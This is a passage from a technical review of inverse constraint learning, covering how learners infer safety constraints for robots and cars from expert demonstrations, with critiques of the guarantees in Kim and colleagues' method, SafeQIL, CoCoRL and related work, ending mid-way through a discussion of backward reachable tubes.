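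"Safe" here means that the expected cost is no higher than the expert's, so if the expert breaks the limit, the learner may too. As with the limit on broken plates, a limit on expected cost can still allow serious violations in individual runs. If those matter to the designer, the cost function has to reflect this. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, give the example of a rule against using more than 3 units of energy. The cost function could be 1 for any run that exceeds 3 units and 0 otherwise. An expert who never breaks the rule then has an expected cost of zero, and the theorem limits how often the learner breaks it.

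Gaurav and colleagues had earlier proved a stronger result, that a similar procedure converges to the expert's own policy. But their theorem assumes that no other policy earns the same reward as the expert. Task A violates this assumption, because any policy that takes the third action a quarter of the time earns 0.25. They also replaced one step of the procedure with a simpler one to make it practical, and acknowledge that this loses the guarantee. Kim and colleagues assume neither a unique policy nor an optimal expert.

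Their theorem assumes the expert's expected costs are known exactly, and they say they ignore the error from having a limited number of demonstrations, which could be large. With 1,000 candidate cost functions, a standard worst-case bound requires about 2,100 demonstrations to estimate all the expert's costs to within 10% of the largest possible total, with 95% confidence. With 20 demonstrations, the number Kim and colleagues used in their experiments, the same bound allows an error as large as the largest possible total. Real demonstrations usually vary much less than the worst case, so the estimates may still be good, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

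The theorem guarantees only one good round, and the learner can't identify it by checking the true cost. Kim and colleagues return the constraint that does best on validation data, a step the theorem doesn't cover. Syed and Schapire's solution also works here. The learner picks one of the $N$ policies at random at the start of each run, which satisfies both halves of the theorem because the proof bounds the average gap over all the rounds. In the example above, only the first policy is unsafe. After 100 rounds, the mixture has an expected cost of 0.253, just over the limit of 0.25. But one run in a hundred would still follow the policy with a cost of 0.55, which some designers would not accept.

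The guarantee also doesn't cover training. To detect that a constraint is too lax, the algorithm has to work out how a reward-seeking policy would behave under it. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real robot it could mean breaking the true constraint many times. Zhang and colleagues criticize inverse constrained reinforcement learning in general for this. They also object that its methods offer few guarantees of recovering the constraint accurately, but that matters less to a designer who only wants safe performance.

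### Experiments with a walking robot

In 2023, Kim and colleagues tested the algorithm on the "ant", a simulated four-legged robot that earns reward for walking in one direction. One version of the task limited the robot's speed to 0.75, and the other required it to stay on one side of a sloping line. The experts were policies trained with the true constraint, and the learner received 20 of their trajectories. Kim and colleagues restricted the learned cost to a linear function of the robot's speed or position to see whether the algorithm could both perform safely and recover the constraint.

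The table shows averages over three training runs. Rewards and costs are differences from the expert's totals, and the experts' rewards were above 1,000.

| Constraint | Round | Error in the learned constraint | Reward compared with the expert | True cost compared with the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 1 | 0.052 | 569 lower | 270 lower |
| Position | 10 | 0.000 | 72 higher | 134 lower |
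| Speed | 1 | 0.249 | 12 lower | 244 higher |
| Speed | 10 | 0.006 | 47 higher | 22 higher |

After ten rounds, Kim and colleagues had recovered both constraints almost exactly. The position policy was safer than the expert and earned slightly more reward. The speed policy also earned more reward, but its cost was still a little above the expert's, which the theorem permits after a finite number of rounds. It matters which policy the learner keeps, because after the first round one policy was far too cautious and the other was clearly unsafe.

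Kim and colleagues then made the experts worse by adding random noise to every action. The learner no longer recovered the true constraints exactly, but its policies still earned more reward than the noisy experts and were about as safe, as the theorem predicts. This is the most direct evidence that a learner can perform safely and well when recovery fails, but it covers only two simple constraints on one robot. The learner also only had to be as safe as a noisy expert, which may be an easier standard to meet.

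The code also departs from the algorithm in the theorem. It fits the cost function by regression, with a target of 1 for the learner's behaviour and −1 for the expert's, instead of running a no-regret method. It also starts with a looser limit than the expert's cost and tightens it gradually, because a bad early constraint could prevent the policy from learning anything. The experiments therefore support the general approach more than the theorem. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses a similar loop, in which a classifier learns to separate the states the learner visits from those the expert visits, and the policy treats the classifier as its constraint.

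### Learning a policy without learning a constraint

If the constraint is only a means to a safe policy, a learner could try to learn the policy without recovering the constraint. The simplest way is to copy the expert's actions, but Abbeel and Ng point out that copying a driver's path wouldn't work on a highway, where the traffic is different every time. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) instead trains a policy to match the expert's occupancy measure as closely as possible, which amounts to matching a separate feature for every state-action pair. A perfect match would give the policy the expert's cost under any cost function, but also the expert's reward, so the policy could not improve on a poor expert.

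*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) also uses the known reward. Its algorithm, SafeQIL, trains a classifier to estimate how likely a state is to come from the demonstrations. The agent receives the task reward in states that look familiar, a penalty in states that don't, and a blend of the two in between. SafeQIL also caps the estimated value of an action in an unfamiliar state at the value of a comparable demonstrated action. This is meant to stop optimistic reward estimates from drawing the agent into unfamiliar states, while still letting it learn how to return to familiar ones.

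Papadopoulos and Vouros prove that demonstrated actions have the highest values if the classifier outputs only yes or no, but they note that this isn't guaranteed with the probabilities SafeQIL uses. Either way, the values are the agent's own estimates and the result doesn't bound the true cost, so SafeQIL has no equivalent of Theorem 3.1.

SafeQIL was tested on four simulated tasks: navigating among obstacles, circling within a boundary, pressing buttons and pushing an object. For each task, people controlling the robot with a keyboard provided 40 demonstrations, none of which incurred any cost. The table gives the average reward followed by the average cost for SafeQIL; VICRL, which learns a probability distribution over constraints; SAC-GAIL, which only imitates; and SAC, an ordinary reinforcement learner that ignores safety.

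| Task | People | SafeQIL | VICRL | SAC-GAIL | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigating | 11.4 / 0 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 7.2 / 44.8 | 27.5 / 49.2 |
| Circling | 24.3 / 0 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 11.9 / 34.0 | 58.8 / 392.2 |
| Pressing buttons | 14.1 / 0 | −3.8 / 70.1 | −14.1 / 34.7 | 0.1 / 98.2 | 19.5 / 299.3 |
| Pushing | 7.5 / 0 | −0.6 / 57.2 | −9.1 / 55.8 | 0.8 / 88.0 | 1.5 / 245.4 |

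Papadopoulos and Vouros emphasise that SafeQIL reduced the cost by between 30% and 92% compared with SAC. It was also safer than pure imitation on all four tasks. VICRL was safer than SafeQIL on the circling and button tasks and about equally safe on the pushing task, but its reward was much lower on the button and pushing tasks.

The results are poor by the standard of safe performance. None of the algorithms was as safe as the people on any task, and SafeQIL matched their reward only on the circling task. Part of the shortfall comes from the underlying reinforcement learning rather than from inferring constraints. It was too weak for the pushing task, where even SAC earned only 1.5, compared with 7.5 for the people. The theorem of Kim and colleagues rules out this problem by assuming that the policy player finds the best policy in every round.

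The results also come from only three training runs per task and varied widely. SafeQIL's average cost of 70.1 for pressing buttons had a standard deviation of 73. In a separate test on the navigation task, removing the ceiling on unfamiliar actions lowered the average cost from 34.2 to 29.0 but raised its standard deviation from 2.7 to 14.0. Papadopoulos and Vouros conclude that the ceiling makes the agent more consistent, although three runs are few for comparing variability.

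## Does a constraint learned from several tasks hold for new tasks?

A learner can match the expert on one task with a cost function that is wrong almost everywhere. Whether it can reuse that cost function depends on the next task. Suppose the dynamics and the constraint stay the same and only the reward changes, as when a robot does different jobs in one kitchen.

### When a wrong cost does harm

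In the three-action example, the true costs are 0, 0.4 and 1 and the limit is 0.25. Suppose a learner has the first and third costs right but assumes that the second is $x$. It is then given *task C*, with the reward (0, 0.1, 1). The second action earns $0.1/x$ per unit of assumed cost, and the third earns 1. For any $x$ above 0.1, whether 0.2, 0.4 or 10, the learner uses the whole limit on the third action and plays (0.75, 0, 0.25), which is also the best policy under the true constraint.

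The error matters when $x$ is below 0.1. At $x=0$, the second action appears to have zero cost, so the learner plays (0, 0.75, 0.25). This policy has a true cost of 0.55 and is the one that had to be ruled out in the single-task game.

Fewer values of $x$ work well on task B, which rewards only the second action. As before, a learner with $x=1$ is safe but earns 0.25 instead of 0.625, and a learner with $x=0$ breaks the limit, with a true cost of 0.4. The same happens with $x=0.2$, which was harmless on task C.

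An estimate that is too low is therefore dangerous only on tasks that reward the second action enough. To rule out such errors, a learner needs demonstrations from tasks that reward the same actions as its future tasks.

### Learning one constraint from many tasks

Kim and colleagues extend their game between a policy player and a constraint player to $K$ tasks. Each task has a known reward and its own expert, and one constraint player serves them all. Their algorithm works as follows:

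1. Discard every candidate cost function under which any of the experts would exceed the limit.
2. For each task, find the policy with the highest reward that stays within the limit under the current cost function.
3. From the remaining candidates, choose the cost function that makes all the policies found so far, across all the tasks, look as costly as possible compared with the experts. A regularisation term again prevents sudden jumps.
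4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then return the cost function that does best on validation data.

The single-task game used the expert's own cost as the limit. A new task has no expert whose cost could set the limit, so the multi-task game uses the same limit for every task. Kim and colleagues again set this limit to zero by subtracting the true limit from every cost.

With task A alone, the constraint player could raise $x$ to 1. The expert for task B takes the second action 62.5% of the time, at an assumed cost of $0.625x$, so step 1 now discards every $x$ above 0.4. If the first guess is $x=0$, the learner takes the second action on task B more often than the expert does. The constraint player then raises $x$ as far as it can, to the true value of 0.4.

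### The ten-task maze

In 2023, Kim and colleagues tested the algorithm in the same maze where a network trained on one task had added false walls. The simulated ant could walk through the walls but incurred a cost of 1 for each step inside one. Each of the ten tasks had its goal in a different cell of the rightmost column, and the ant started at the top left or bottom left. The learner received demonstrations for all ten tasks but not the locations of the real walls.

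Kim and colleagues represented the constraint with a neural network. To see what it had learned, they divided the maze into 100 cells, of which 36 were wall. They compared a network trained on all ten tasks with a network trained on one task, and with two ways of combining ten networks, each trained on a different task. Every method found all 36 wall cells, so the only mistakes were open cells marked as wall. The table gives counts from their maps.

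| How the learner obtained the constraint | False wall cells, out of 64 free cells | Goals inside a false wall, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One task | 15 | 7 |
| Ten separate networks, average output | 16 | 6 |
| Ten separate networks, highest output | 33 | 10 |
| One network trained on all ten tasks | 0 | 0 |

Combining the separate networks failed because each one tends to mark as forbidden whatever its own expert didn't visit. Taking the highest output keeps every network's false constraints. Averaging is little better, since only one or two experts may have needed a particular cell on the far right, and the other experts' networks can outweigh theirs. A single network trained on all the data can learn from one expert's visit that the cell is safe.

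The multi-task learner matched the experts' reward and safety after one round, before it had fully recovered the walls. But Kim and colleagues tested it on the same ten tasks it had learned from. Correctly recovered walls would be enough for any other goal in this maze, but the ten training goals fill a whole column, which is unusually good coverage. So the experiment is strong evidence for pooling demonstrations but only indirect evidence about new tasks.

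*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* later adopted the multi-task algorithm, and *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) used the same set-up for navigation tasks with different starts and goals but the same fixed obstacle.

### How many tasks are enough

To say anything about unseen tasks, Kim and colleagues assume that every task, old or new, comes independently from the same distribution. For a cost function $c$, let $V(c)$ be the average difference in cost between the learner's policy and the expert's over that whole distribution. The learner can only estimate $V(c)$ from the $K$ tasks it has seen. By their Lemma 3.3, its estimates for all the candidates in $F$ are within $\alpha$ of the true values, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

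$$K\ \ge\ O\!\left(\ln\frac{|F|}{\delta}\cdot\frac{(2H)^2}{\alpha^2}\right),$$

where $|F|$ is the number of candidates and $H$ is the number of steps in a run. For 1,000 candidates, a 5% chance of failure and an error of $0.2H$, this gives $\ln(20{,}000)\times 100$, or about 990 tasks, up to a constant factor.

The proof shows what that constant is. Its inequality gives about 530 tasks if the cost difference always lies between $-H$ and $H$. But Kim and colleagues allow costs from −1 to 1, so the difference can range from $-2H$ to $2H$, which raises the number to about 2,100.

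Theorem 3.5 turns the lemma into a guarantee. With enough tasks, and again with probability at least $1-\delta$, at least one round produces a cost function whose policies satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[J(\pi,c^*)-J(\pi_E,c^*)\bigr]\le\bar\varepsilon H+3\varepsilon H,\qquad \mathbb{E}\bigl[J(\pi,r)-J(\pi_E,r)\bigr]\ge-2\varepsilon H.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over tasks, and $\bar\varepsilon$ is the constraint player's average regret, as before. On average, then, the learner is nearly as safe and nearly as well rewarded as the experts.

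The theorem takes its number of tasks from the lemma, but the published version uses $\varepsilon$ for two different errors. In the lemma, $\varepsilon$ is an error in the total cost of a run, written $\alpha$ above. In the proof of the theorem, it is an error per step, which Kim and colleagues multiply by $H$. The two match if $\alpha=\varepsilon H$. On this reading, 990 tasks correspond to $\varepsilon=0.2$. Putting $\varepsilon=0.2$ directly into the lemma would require $H^2$ times as many tasks, or almost a billion for a run of 1,000 steps.

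Even on the generous reading, the guarantee is loose. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the learner's average cost may exceed the experts' by 0.6 per step, while the limit in the three-action example is only 0.25. By the same formula, reducing that allowance to 0.05 would take about 143,000 tasks. With ten tasks, as in the maze, the formula allows an error of about $2H$, the largest possible difference. The theorem therefore cannot explain why the maze experiment worked so well.

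The reward half needs far fewer tasks than the theorem requires. The learner can earn at least as much reward as the expert whenever the learned constraint permits the expert's policy. A cost function that would rule out that policy on more than 20% of tasks has at most a $0.8^K$ chance of surviving step 1. With 1,000 candidates, 45 tasks are enough for 95% certainty that no such cost function survives.

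### A gap in the safety proof

The safety half has a more serious problem. In the single-task game, the learner's policy could never have a higher cost than the expert's under the current guess of the constraint, because the expert's cost was the limit. In the multi-task game, both only have to stay within a shared limit. If the expert is below that limit, the learner can have a higher cost than the expert and still comply. Kim and colleagues assume in their proof that this doesn't happen.

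The result can be an unsafe policy. Suppose every task is task B, where the true costs after subtracting the limit are (−0.25, 0.15, 0.75). Let the candidates also include the costs (−1, 0, 0) and all mixtures of the two. Under (−1, 0, 0), every policy stays within the limit of zero, so the learner always takes the second action. Its policy's cost is then 0.375 higher than the expert's under these costs, but only 0.15 higher under the true ones. The constraint player maximizes this difference, so it does not switch to the true costs. The constraint player has zero regret, yet the learner exceeds the true limit by 0.15.

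The proof works if the experts reach the learned limit as well as the true one. Otherwise, the bound must include the average amount by which they stay below the learned limit, which the learner can estimate from the demonstrations.

A simpler repair is to have the constraint player compare the learner's cost with the limit instead of with the expert's cost. In the example, the wrong costs would then score 0 and the true ones 0.15, so the player would switch to the true ones. The learner's average cost would exceed the true limit by at most the regret plus the sampling error, by the same argument as in the single-task game. This requires every expert to obey the true limit, because step 1 could otherwise discard the true cost function. Kim and colleagues assume only that the experts obey it on average.

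### Rare tasks

A guarantee about the average gives little assurance about a rare task. Suppose 999 tasks in 1,000 are task A and the other is task B. A learner with $x=0.2$ behaves perfectly on task A and exceeds the limit by 0.15 on task B. Its average excess is 0.00015, far too small for the theorem to rule out. A sample of 990 tasks also has a 37% chance of not including task B at all. A robot that does 20 tasks a day would still encounter task B about once every 50 days.

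If the average excess is at most $a$, a task with probability $p$ can have an excess of $a/p$, or more if the learner is safer than the experts on other tasks. This is acceptable if violations are small and their harm adds up, like wear on a machine, but not if a single violation could kill someone.

Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, train an agent on many simulated tasks. The agent must then learn an unknown real task without ever using an unsafe policy. They assume that at least one policy satisfies the constraints of all the tasks with some margin. The agent starts from such a policy and gradually mixes in more rewarding ones.

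This assumption is easy to meet when all the tasks share dynamics and a constraint, because a policy that is safe under one reward is safe under every other. In the three-action example, always taking the first action would meet it. But the agent in Ni and Kamgarpour's work also observes the cost of its actions, both in the simulator and on the real task, and nobody can supply those costs in inverse constraint learning. Ni and Kamgarpour's guarantee also holds only with high probability, because the practice tasks are a random sample.

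### Counting mistakes over a sequence of tasks

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) counts the learner's mistakes across tasks, without assuming that the tasks are drawn from a distribution. In its model, a person has the same unknown reward in every task, covering matters such as courtesy to pedestrians, and each task adds a known reward, such as one for parking successfully. The learner proposes a policy for each task. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than $\varepsilon$, it counts as a mistake and the person demonstrates the right behaviour.

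If the learner can choose the tasks, it needs only $O(\log(1/\varepsilon))$ demonstrations to find the unknown reward of every state to within $\varepsilon$. Amin and colleagues construct an environment in which the person can either stay in a state or leave for a reference state with a reward of zero. Staying shows that the state's unknown reward and the task's known reward add up to at least zero. The learner can therefore run a binary search for all the states at once, adjusting the known rewards after each demonstration. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations locate each one to within 0.01, however many states there are.

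If the learner has no say in the tasks, it may never find the reward. Someone could give it the same task for ever, which would reveal nothing new, though after one demonstration the learner would also make no more mistakes. For this case, Amin and colleagues keep an ellipsoid that contains all the rewards still in contention and act on the one at its centre. Each mistake rules out half of the ellipsoid, and a new, smaller ellipsoid encloses what is left. The number of mistakes is at most

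$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon},$$

where $d$ is one less than the number of states. For a gridworld with 36 cells and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is about 13,800. They also prove that an adversary can force any learner to make on the order of $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ mistakes, so some dependence on the size of the problem is unavoidable.

They also consider a learner that can choose the rewards but not the environment. Its accuracy in recovering the unknown reward depends on how much the available policies' occupancy measures differ in every direction. If the agent's actions have no effect, the learner learns nothing about that reward.

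These bounds hold for any sequence of tasks, so they cover rare tasks in a way that an average doesn't. But they limit only the number of mistakes, so the learner could still make its worst mistake on the most dangerous task. The person also has to check the learner's policy on every task, ideally before the learner uses it. Kim and colleagues point out that their method needs neither this supervision nor a choice of tasks.

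Recent work bounds the total loss instead. In *online inverse linear optimisation*, the learner picks an option in each round and then sees which one the expert would have picked. The options can be policies because expected reward is linear in the occupancy measure. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) gives an efficient method whose total loss over $N$ rounds grows at most in proportion to $d\ln N$, with an extra term if the expert makes mistakes.

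Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, gives a bound that no longer depends on the number of rounds. The expected total loss is at most $2^{21}\sqrt d$, and no method can improve on the order of $\sqrt d$. The result is mainly of theoretical interest for now, because the constant is about two million and Sakaue leaves open whether a fast algorithm can achieve the same rate.

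All of these results concern an unknown reward that stays the same from task to task, and a limit on average cost doesn't behave like a fixed reward. The penalty that stands in for the limit has to double when the task's reward doubles, as in the three-action example at the start. A complete ban is closer to a fixed reward, because a penalty large enough to outweigh any reward available in any of the tasks has the same effect in all of them. For other constraints, the learner has to rescale the penalty for each task, as the method of Kim and colleagues does.

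## Can a learner stay safe when the experts' rewards are unknown?

Most methods for learning constraints need to know the reward, because they infer constraints from reward that the expert passed up. Recorded behaviour rarely includes the reward. For example, a camera at a junction shows how people drive, but not where they are going or how much of a hurry they are in. Chou, Ozay and Berenson's *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) allows for an uncertain reward, but its method needs the dynamics in closed form. Zhang and colleagues learn the dynamics, but their main method needs the reward.

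*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL). It relies only on the experts' behaviour having been safe, and doesn't try to explain why they behaved as they did.

### Why an inferred reward is not enough

Proposition 1 in the paper shows that it can be unsafe to take the simpler approach of ignoring the constraint, using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward that explains the expert, and then maximising that reward. On task A in the three-action example, the inferred reward would have to make the first and third actions tie, so always taking the third action would be as good as the expert's policy under that reward.

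An entropy bonus could break the tie in favour of the expert's frequencies, but that would help only on the demonstrated task. To act safely on a new task, the learner has to separate what the experts wanted from what they had to avoid. It could try to learn one penalty shared by all the experts and add it to the new task's reward.

Proposition 2 shows that such a penalty may not exist, even if the learner knows the experts' rewards. Suppose there are two actions and a separate constraint on each, so that neither may be taken more than half the time. The only safe policy is to flip a fair coin. Without the constraints, the coin flip is optimal only if the penalty makes both actions equally attractive. A task that rewards both actions equally therefore needs the same penalty on each, while a task that rewards only the second action needs a larger penalty on that action, so no fixed penalty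 works for both tasks.

Kim and colleagues reply that this result doesn't apply to their method, because they scale the penalty separately for each task. In the coin-flip example, they could penalise only the second action and multiply the penalty by 0 on the first task and by 1 on the second. But this wouldn't work on a third task that rewards only the first action, since no multiple of the penalty would make that action less attractive. With two constraints, the learner needs two cost functions, each with its own multiplier. Scaling also doesn't help when the rewards are unknown, because the learner needs the experts' rewards to work out the penalty.

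### Building a safe set from demonstrations

Because expected cost is linear in the occupancy measure, any mixture of safe policies is also safe. For experts $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k$, the learner can therefore use the set

$$S=\Bigl\{\pi:\ d_\pi=\sum_i \alpha_i\,d_{\pi_i},\quad \alpha_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i\alpha_i=1\Bigr\}.$$

This is the *convex hull* of the demonstrations, the smallest set that contains them and every mixture of them. Theorem 1 states that every policy in $S$ is safe, and the proof takes one line:

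$$J(\pi,c)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,J(\pi_i,c)\le\sum_i\alpha_i\,b=b.$$

The argument works for any number of constraints and doesn't require the experts to be good at their tasks. It also holds for every new task, whereas Kim and colleagues' guarantee, which assumes known rewards, covers only an average over tasks like those already seen.

To use the set, the learner writes each flat side of the hull as a linear constraint, then gives these constraints and the new task's reward to an ordinary constrained reinforcement learning algorithm. In large problems, Lindner and colleagues replace the occupancy measure with the averages of $d$ known features. The same proof holds if every true cost is a weighted sum of those features.

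Suppose the learner has seen only the experts for tasks A and B, who play (0.75, 0, 0.25) and (0.375, 0.625, 0). The hull is the line segment between these two policies. The learner can do as well as possible on any task where one of these policies is the best safe one. But if a new task, task D, rewards only the first action, the learner will follow the expert for task A and earn 0.75, although it could safely have earned 1. Its policy regret, the reward lost against the best safe policy, is 0.25.

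The learner needs this caution because it doesn't know that always taking the first action has no cost. The same two experts would also be optimal if the true costs were (1, 0.6, 0) with a limit of 0.75, which would make always taking the first action unsafe. In that case, the expert for task A might have been rewarded only for the first action, and the expert for task B might have been rewarded 1 for the first action and 0.9 for the second. Both would then have gone exactly to the limit. Knowing the experts' rewards would rule out this explanation.

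More generally, Corollary 1 shows that for any policy outside $S$, there are rewards and constraints under which all the experts are optimal and that policy is unsafe, so no larger set can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions.

Lindner and colleagues also show that, if the experts are optimal and the rewards aren't trivial, the learner can prove a policy *unsafe* when it lies beyond one expert in a direction away from all the others. In the three-action example, no possible policy lies in such a position, even if experts have demonstrated all three corners of the safe triangle. The learner stays safe by keeping within what the experts have demonstrated, but it may never be able to prove that any other policy is unsafe.

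### How many experts are enough

A third expert, who pursues task D and always takes the first action, would complete the triangle and remove the regret on every task, so three well-chosen demonstrations are enough. If the tasks arrive at random, the learner may need more than three to see all the corners.

Theorem 3 covers this case. It assumes that old and new tasks come from the same distribution, that rewards are weighted sums of the features, and that every expert is optimal. If the true safe set has at most $v$ corners, the chance of any regret on a new task is at most $\delta$ after

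$$k\ge\frac{\ln(\delta/v)}{\ln(1-\delta/v)}$$

demonstrations. For three corners and a 5% chance of failure, that is about 244.

The bound is much looser than necessary. Regret arises only if all $k$ experts missed the corner that is best for the new task. For a corner that is best with probability $P$, the chance that it is best for the new task and all $k$ experts missed it is $P(1-P)^k$. When $P$ is large, the proof drops the factor $P$. If we keep it and add the probabilities for the three corners, 15 demonstrations are enough for any distribution of tasks.

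In larger problems, the number of corners can be enormous. Lindner and colleagues write that it is typically on the order of $n^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}$ for $n$ constraints and $d$ features. Their gridworld has four constraints and 500 state-action pairs, so this formula gives more than $10^{150}$ corners. We can therefore infer little from the theorem about how quickly the method learns in practice.

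Rare tasks are less dangerous with CoCoRL than with the known-reward method. If no expert has demonstrated a rare task, the learner may do it badly, but will still do it safely.

A further theorem covers noisy experts, who may choose any safe policy but are more likely to choose those with higher reward. The learner's regret shrinks towards zero as demonstrations accumulate, because some experts will eventually choose policies very close to each corner. The theorem's stronger claim, that the learner will probably have zero regret after finitely many demonstrations, can't be right when policies vary continuously, because a noisy expert has zero probability of choosing a policy exactly at a corner. The proof makes this error by treating a probability density as a probability.

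### Estimating what the experts do

The safety guarantee depends on knowing each expert's average behaviour, which takes repeated observation. If the learner sees the expert for task A act only once, there is a 25% chance that it sees the third action, and it would then include "always take the third action" in its safe set.

Theorem 5 says how many observations keep the error small. For the experts on tasks A and B, it asks for about 2,200 observations of each to be 95% confident that no policy in the estimated set exceeds the limit by more than 0.05. (In problems with many steps, the published formula can ask for too few. It divides by $1-\gamma$, but the inequality behind it requires $(1-\gamma)^2$.)

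If even a small violation is unacceptable, the learner can put a confidence region around each expert's estimated behaviour and keep only the policies that lie in the hull for all possible true values in those regions. These policies are all safe with high probability, but there may be none if the regions are large. Lindner and colleagues note that a learner that sees only one run from each expert needs another assumption, such as that every individual run was safe.

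### Experiments in a gridworld and at a junction

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL on 10-by-10 grids with 20 goal cells and 10 cells that limited how often the agent could visit them. They repeated each experiment with 100 random seeds. CoCoRL was consistently safe, and its reward approached that of the best safe policy as the number of demonstrations grew.

They compared CoCoRL with three versions of inverse reinforcement learning. One averaged the rewards inferred from the experts, another inferred a separate reward for each expert plus a shared penalty, and the third was given the experts' rewards and inferred only the shared penalty. None reliably learned safe policies. The version that was given the rewards earned high rewards but broke the constraints, as Proposition 2 would suggest. All three add a fixed penalty to the new reward, so these results don't show how CoCoRL compares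 with a method that rescales the penalty for each task, such as Kim and colleagues' method.

The second test used a driving simulator in which a car approaches a four-way junction. The car could spend at most 20% of steps above the speed limit, 20% too close to another car, 10% off the road, and 5% in a collision. A real road would need a far stricter limit on collisions. The demonstrations came from simulated drivers with different destinations and different preferences about speed and steering.

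CoCoRL was again safe, and with about 200 demonstrations it also earned a high reward. With fewer, the policy search sometimes found no policy in the safe set, so the car stopped before the junction and earned nothing. Inverse reinforcement learning earned a decent reward and usually avoided crashes, but it violated the speed limit and the required distance when they conflicted with the reward. It violated the constraints more often when the task changed, probably because the penalty was no longer the right size.

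In both environments, Lindner and colleagues also changed the conditions between learning and testing. In the gridworld, 20% of moves were random during learning and none were during the test. At the junction, the other drivers were defensive during learning and aggressive during the test. CoCoRL remained safe, while copying the experts' policies became unsafe. The proof of Theorem 1 helps to explain the difference. If the true costs and limits stay the same, any policy whose feature averages lie in the hull is safe, whatever the dynamics. But if the dynamics change, such a policy may not exist.

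### Can the learner do anything new?

Kim and colleagues call CoCoRL "elegant" but object that it can only replay what the experts did, so it might do very badly on a new task. The gridworld results partly support this objection. Lindner and colleagues included a learner that had a perfect copy of each expert's policy and picked the best one for the new reward. As long as the dynamics stayed the same, it performed exactly as well as CoCoRL, because a linear reward is always highest at a corner of the hull, and every corner is one of the demonstrated policies.

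In the driving experiment, the learner saw only cars that turned left or right, yet it learned to drive straight on safely. It could do this because its designers had specified that the choice of direction didn't matter for safety. Lindner and colleagues built the hull from only four of the nine features: speeding, driving too close, colliding and leaving the road. The other five included the direction the car took. If the hull had included direction, going straight on would have been outside it, because no demonstrator did so. They acknowledge that using all the features would require more, and more diverse, demonstrations.

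Even a little such knowledge can help a lot. In the three-action example, a designer who knows that the first action is harmless can add "always take the first action" to the demonstrations. The hull of this policy and the experts' policies for tasks A and B is the whole safe triangle, so the learner earns the full reward of 1 on task D.

It also helps to know that the constraint is a complete ban on certain actions in certain states. Any action an expert took in a state is then permitted in that state, so the learner can join the first half of one route to the second half of another. The hull doesn't allow this. Joining routes could be unsafe if the constraint instead limits total cost. Suppose the limit is 1, and one route incurs its entire cost of 1 in the first half while the other incurs its entire cost of 1 in the second. Both routes are safe, but joining those two halves gives a total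 cost of 2.

### Separating preferences from bans

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* assumes that the experts share a set of forbidden states but weigh known features, such as types of terrain, differently. Its method tries to recover both the forbidden states and the experts' preferences from demonstrations that aren't labelled by expert.

The algorithm alternates between two steps:

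1. Estimate how likely each demonstration is to have come from each type of expert, given the current preferences and forbidden states.
2. Update each type's preferences to fit the demonstrations assigned to it. Then add forbidden states one at a time, much as Scobee and Sastry's algorithm does.

On a 5-by-5 grid, the constraint the algorithm recovered had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods. To test whether modelling the experts separately helped, the researchers also ran the algorithm assuming only one type of expert, although the demonstrations came from two. The table gives averages over 50 sets of demonstrations.

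| Measure | One type of expert | Two types of expert |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error of the constraint | 0.0267 | 0.0233 |
| Share of forbidden cells found | 93.5% | 95.5% |
| Share of cells marked forbidden that really were | 85.7% | 86.9% |

The differences are small compared with the variation between runs, as the standard deviation of the error was more than 0.03. Modelling the experts separately probably explains little of the advantage over the older methods, then. More of it may come from learning the preferences at all, since the older methods take the reward as given.

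Unlike CoCoRL, this algorithm can allow routes that no expert took, but it doesn't guarantee safety. On average it missed about one forbidden cell in 20, and an agent that relied on the result could enter a cell it missed. The designer also has to say in advance how many types of expert there are.

The test also doesn't settle the hardest part of the problem, which is telling a ban from a strong dislike. The forbidden cells were water, which both types of expert disliked anyway. The algorithm learned both the dislike and the ban, but experts who disliked water enough could have produced the same demonstrations without a ban.

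## What goes wrong when the dynamics change?

A learner may have to apply a constraint in a machine that moves differently from the expert's. Suppose it watches a careful driver approach a wall and then has to drive a car with weaker brakes. A car that travels at speed $v$ and brakes at a constant rate $b$ needs a distance of

$$\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

to stop. At 10 m/s, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² has to react 10 metres from the wall, and one that brakes at 2.5 m/s² has to react at 20 metres. The demonstrations may therefore show the first car 15 metres from the wall, still at full speed and perfectly safe. In the second car, a crash would already be unavoidable.

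Control engineers describe this with two sets of states. The *failure set* contains states where the agent has already violated the constraint, such as when the car has hit the wall. The *backward reachable tube* also includes every state from which the agent can no longer avoid a violation. A state includes the car's speed, so the first car's tube extends 10 metres from the wall at 10 m/s but only 40 centimetres at 2 m/s. The two cars have the same failure set, but the second car's tube extends twice as far at every speed.

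*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, by Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, argues that inverse constraint learning finds the tube rather than the failure set. Its theory covers only complete bans, under which the experts never enter the failure set.

### What safe demonstrations can show

Lemma 4.1 in the paper compares two experts with the same dynamics and the same objective. One must stay out of the failure set, and the other must stay out of the whole tube. The lemma states that the same policies are best for both. The proof has two steps:

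- A policy that enters the tube ends up in the failure set, so the first expert has to avoid the tube as well.
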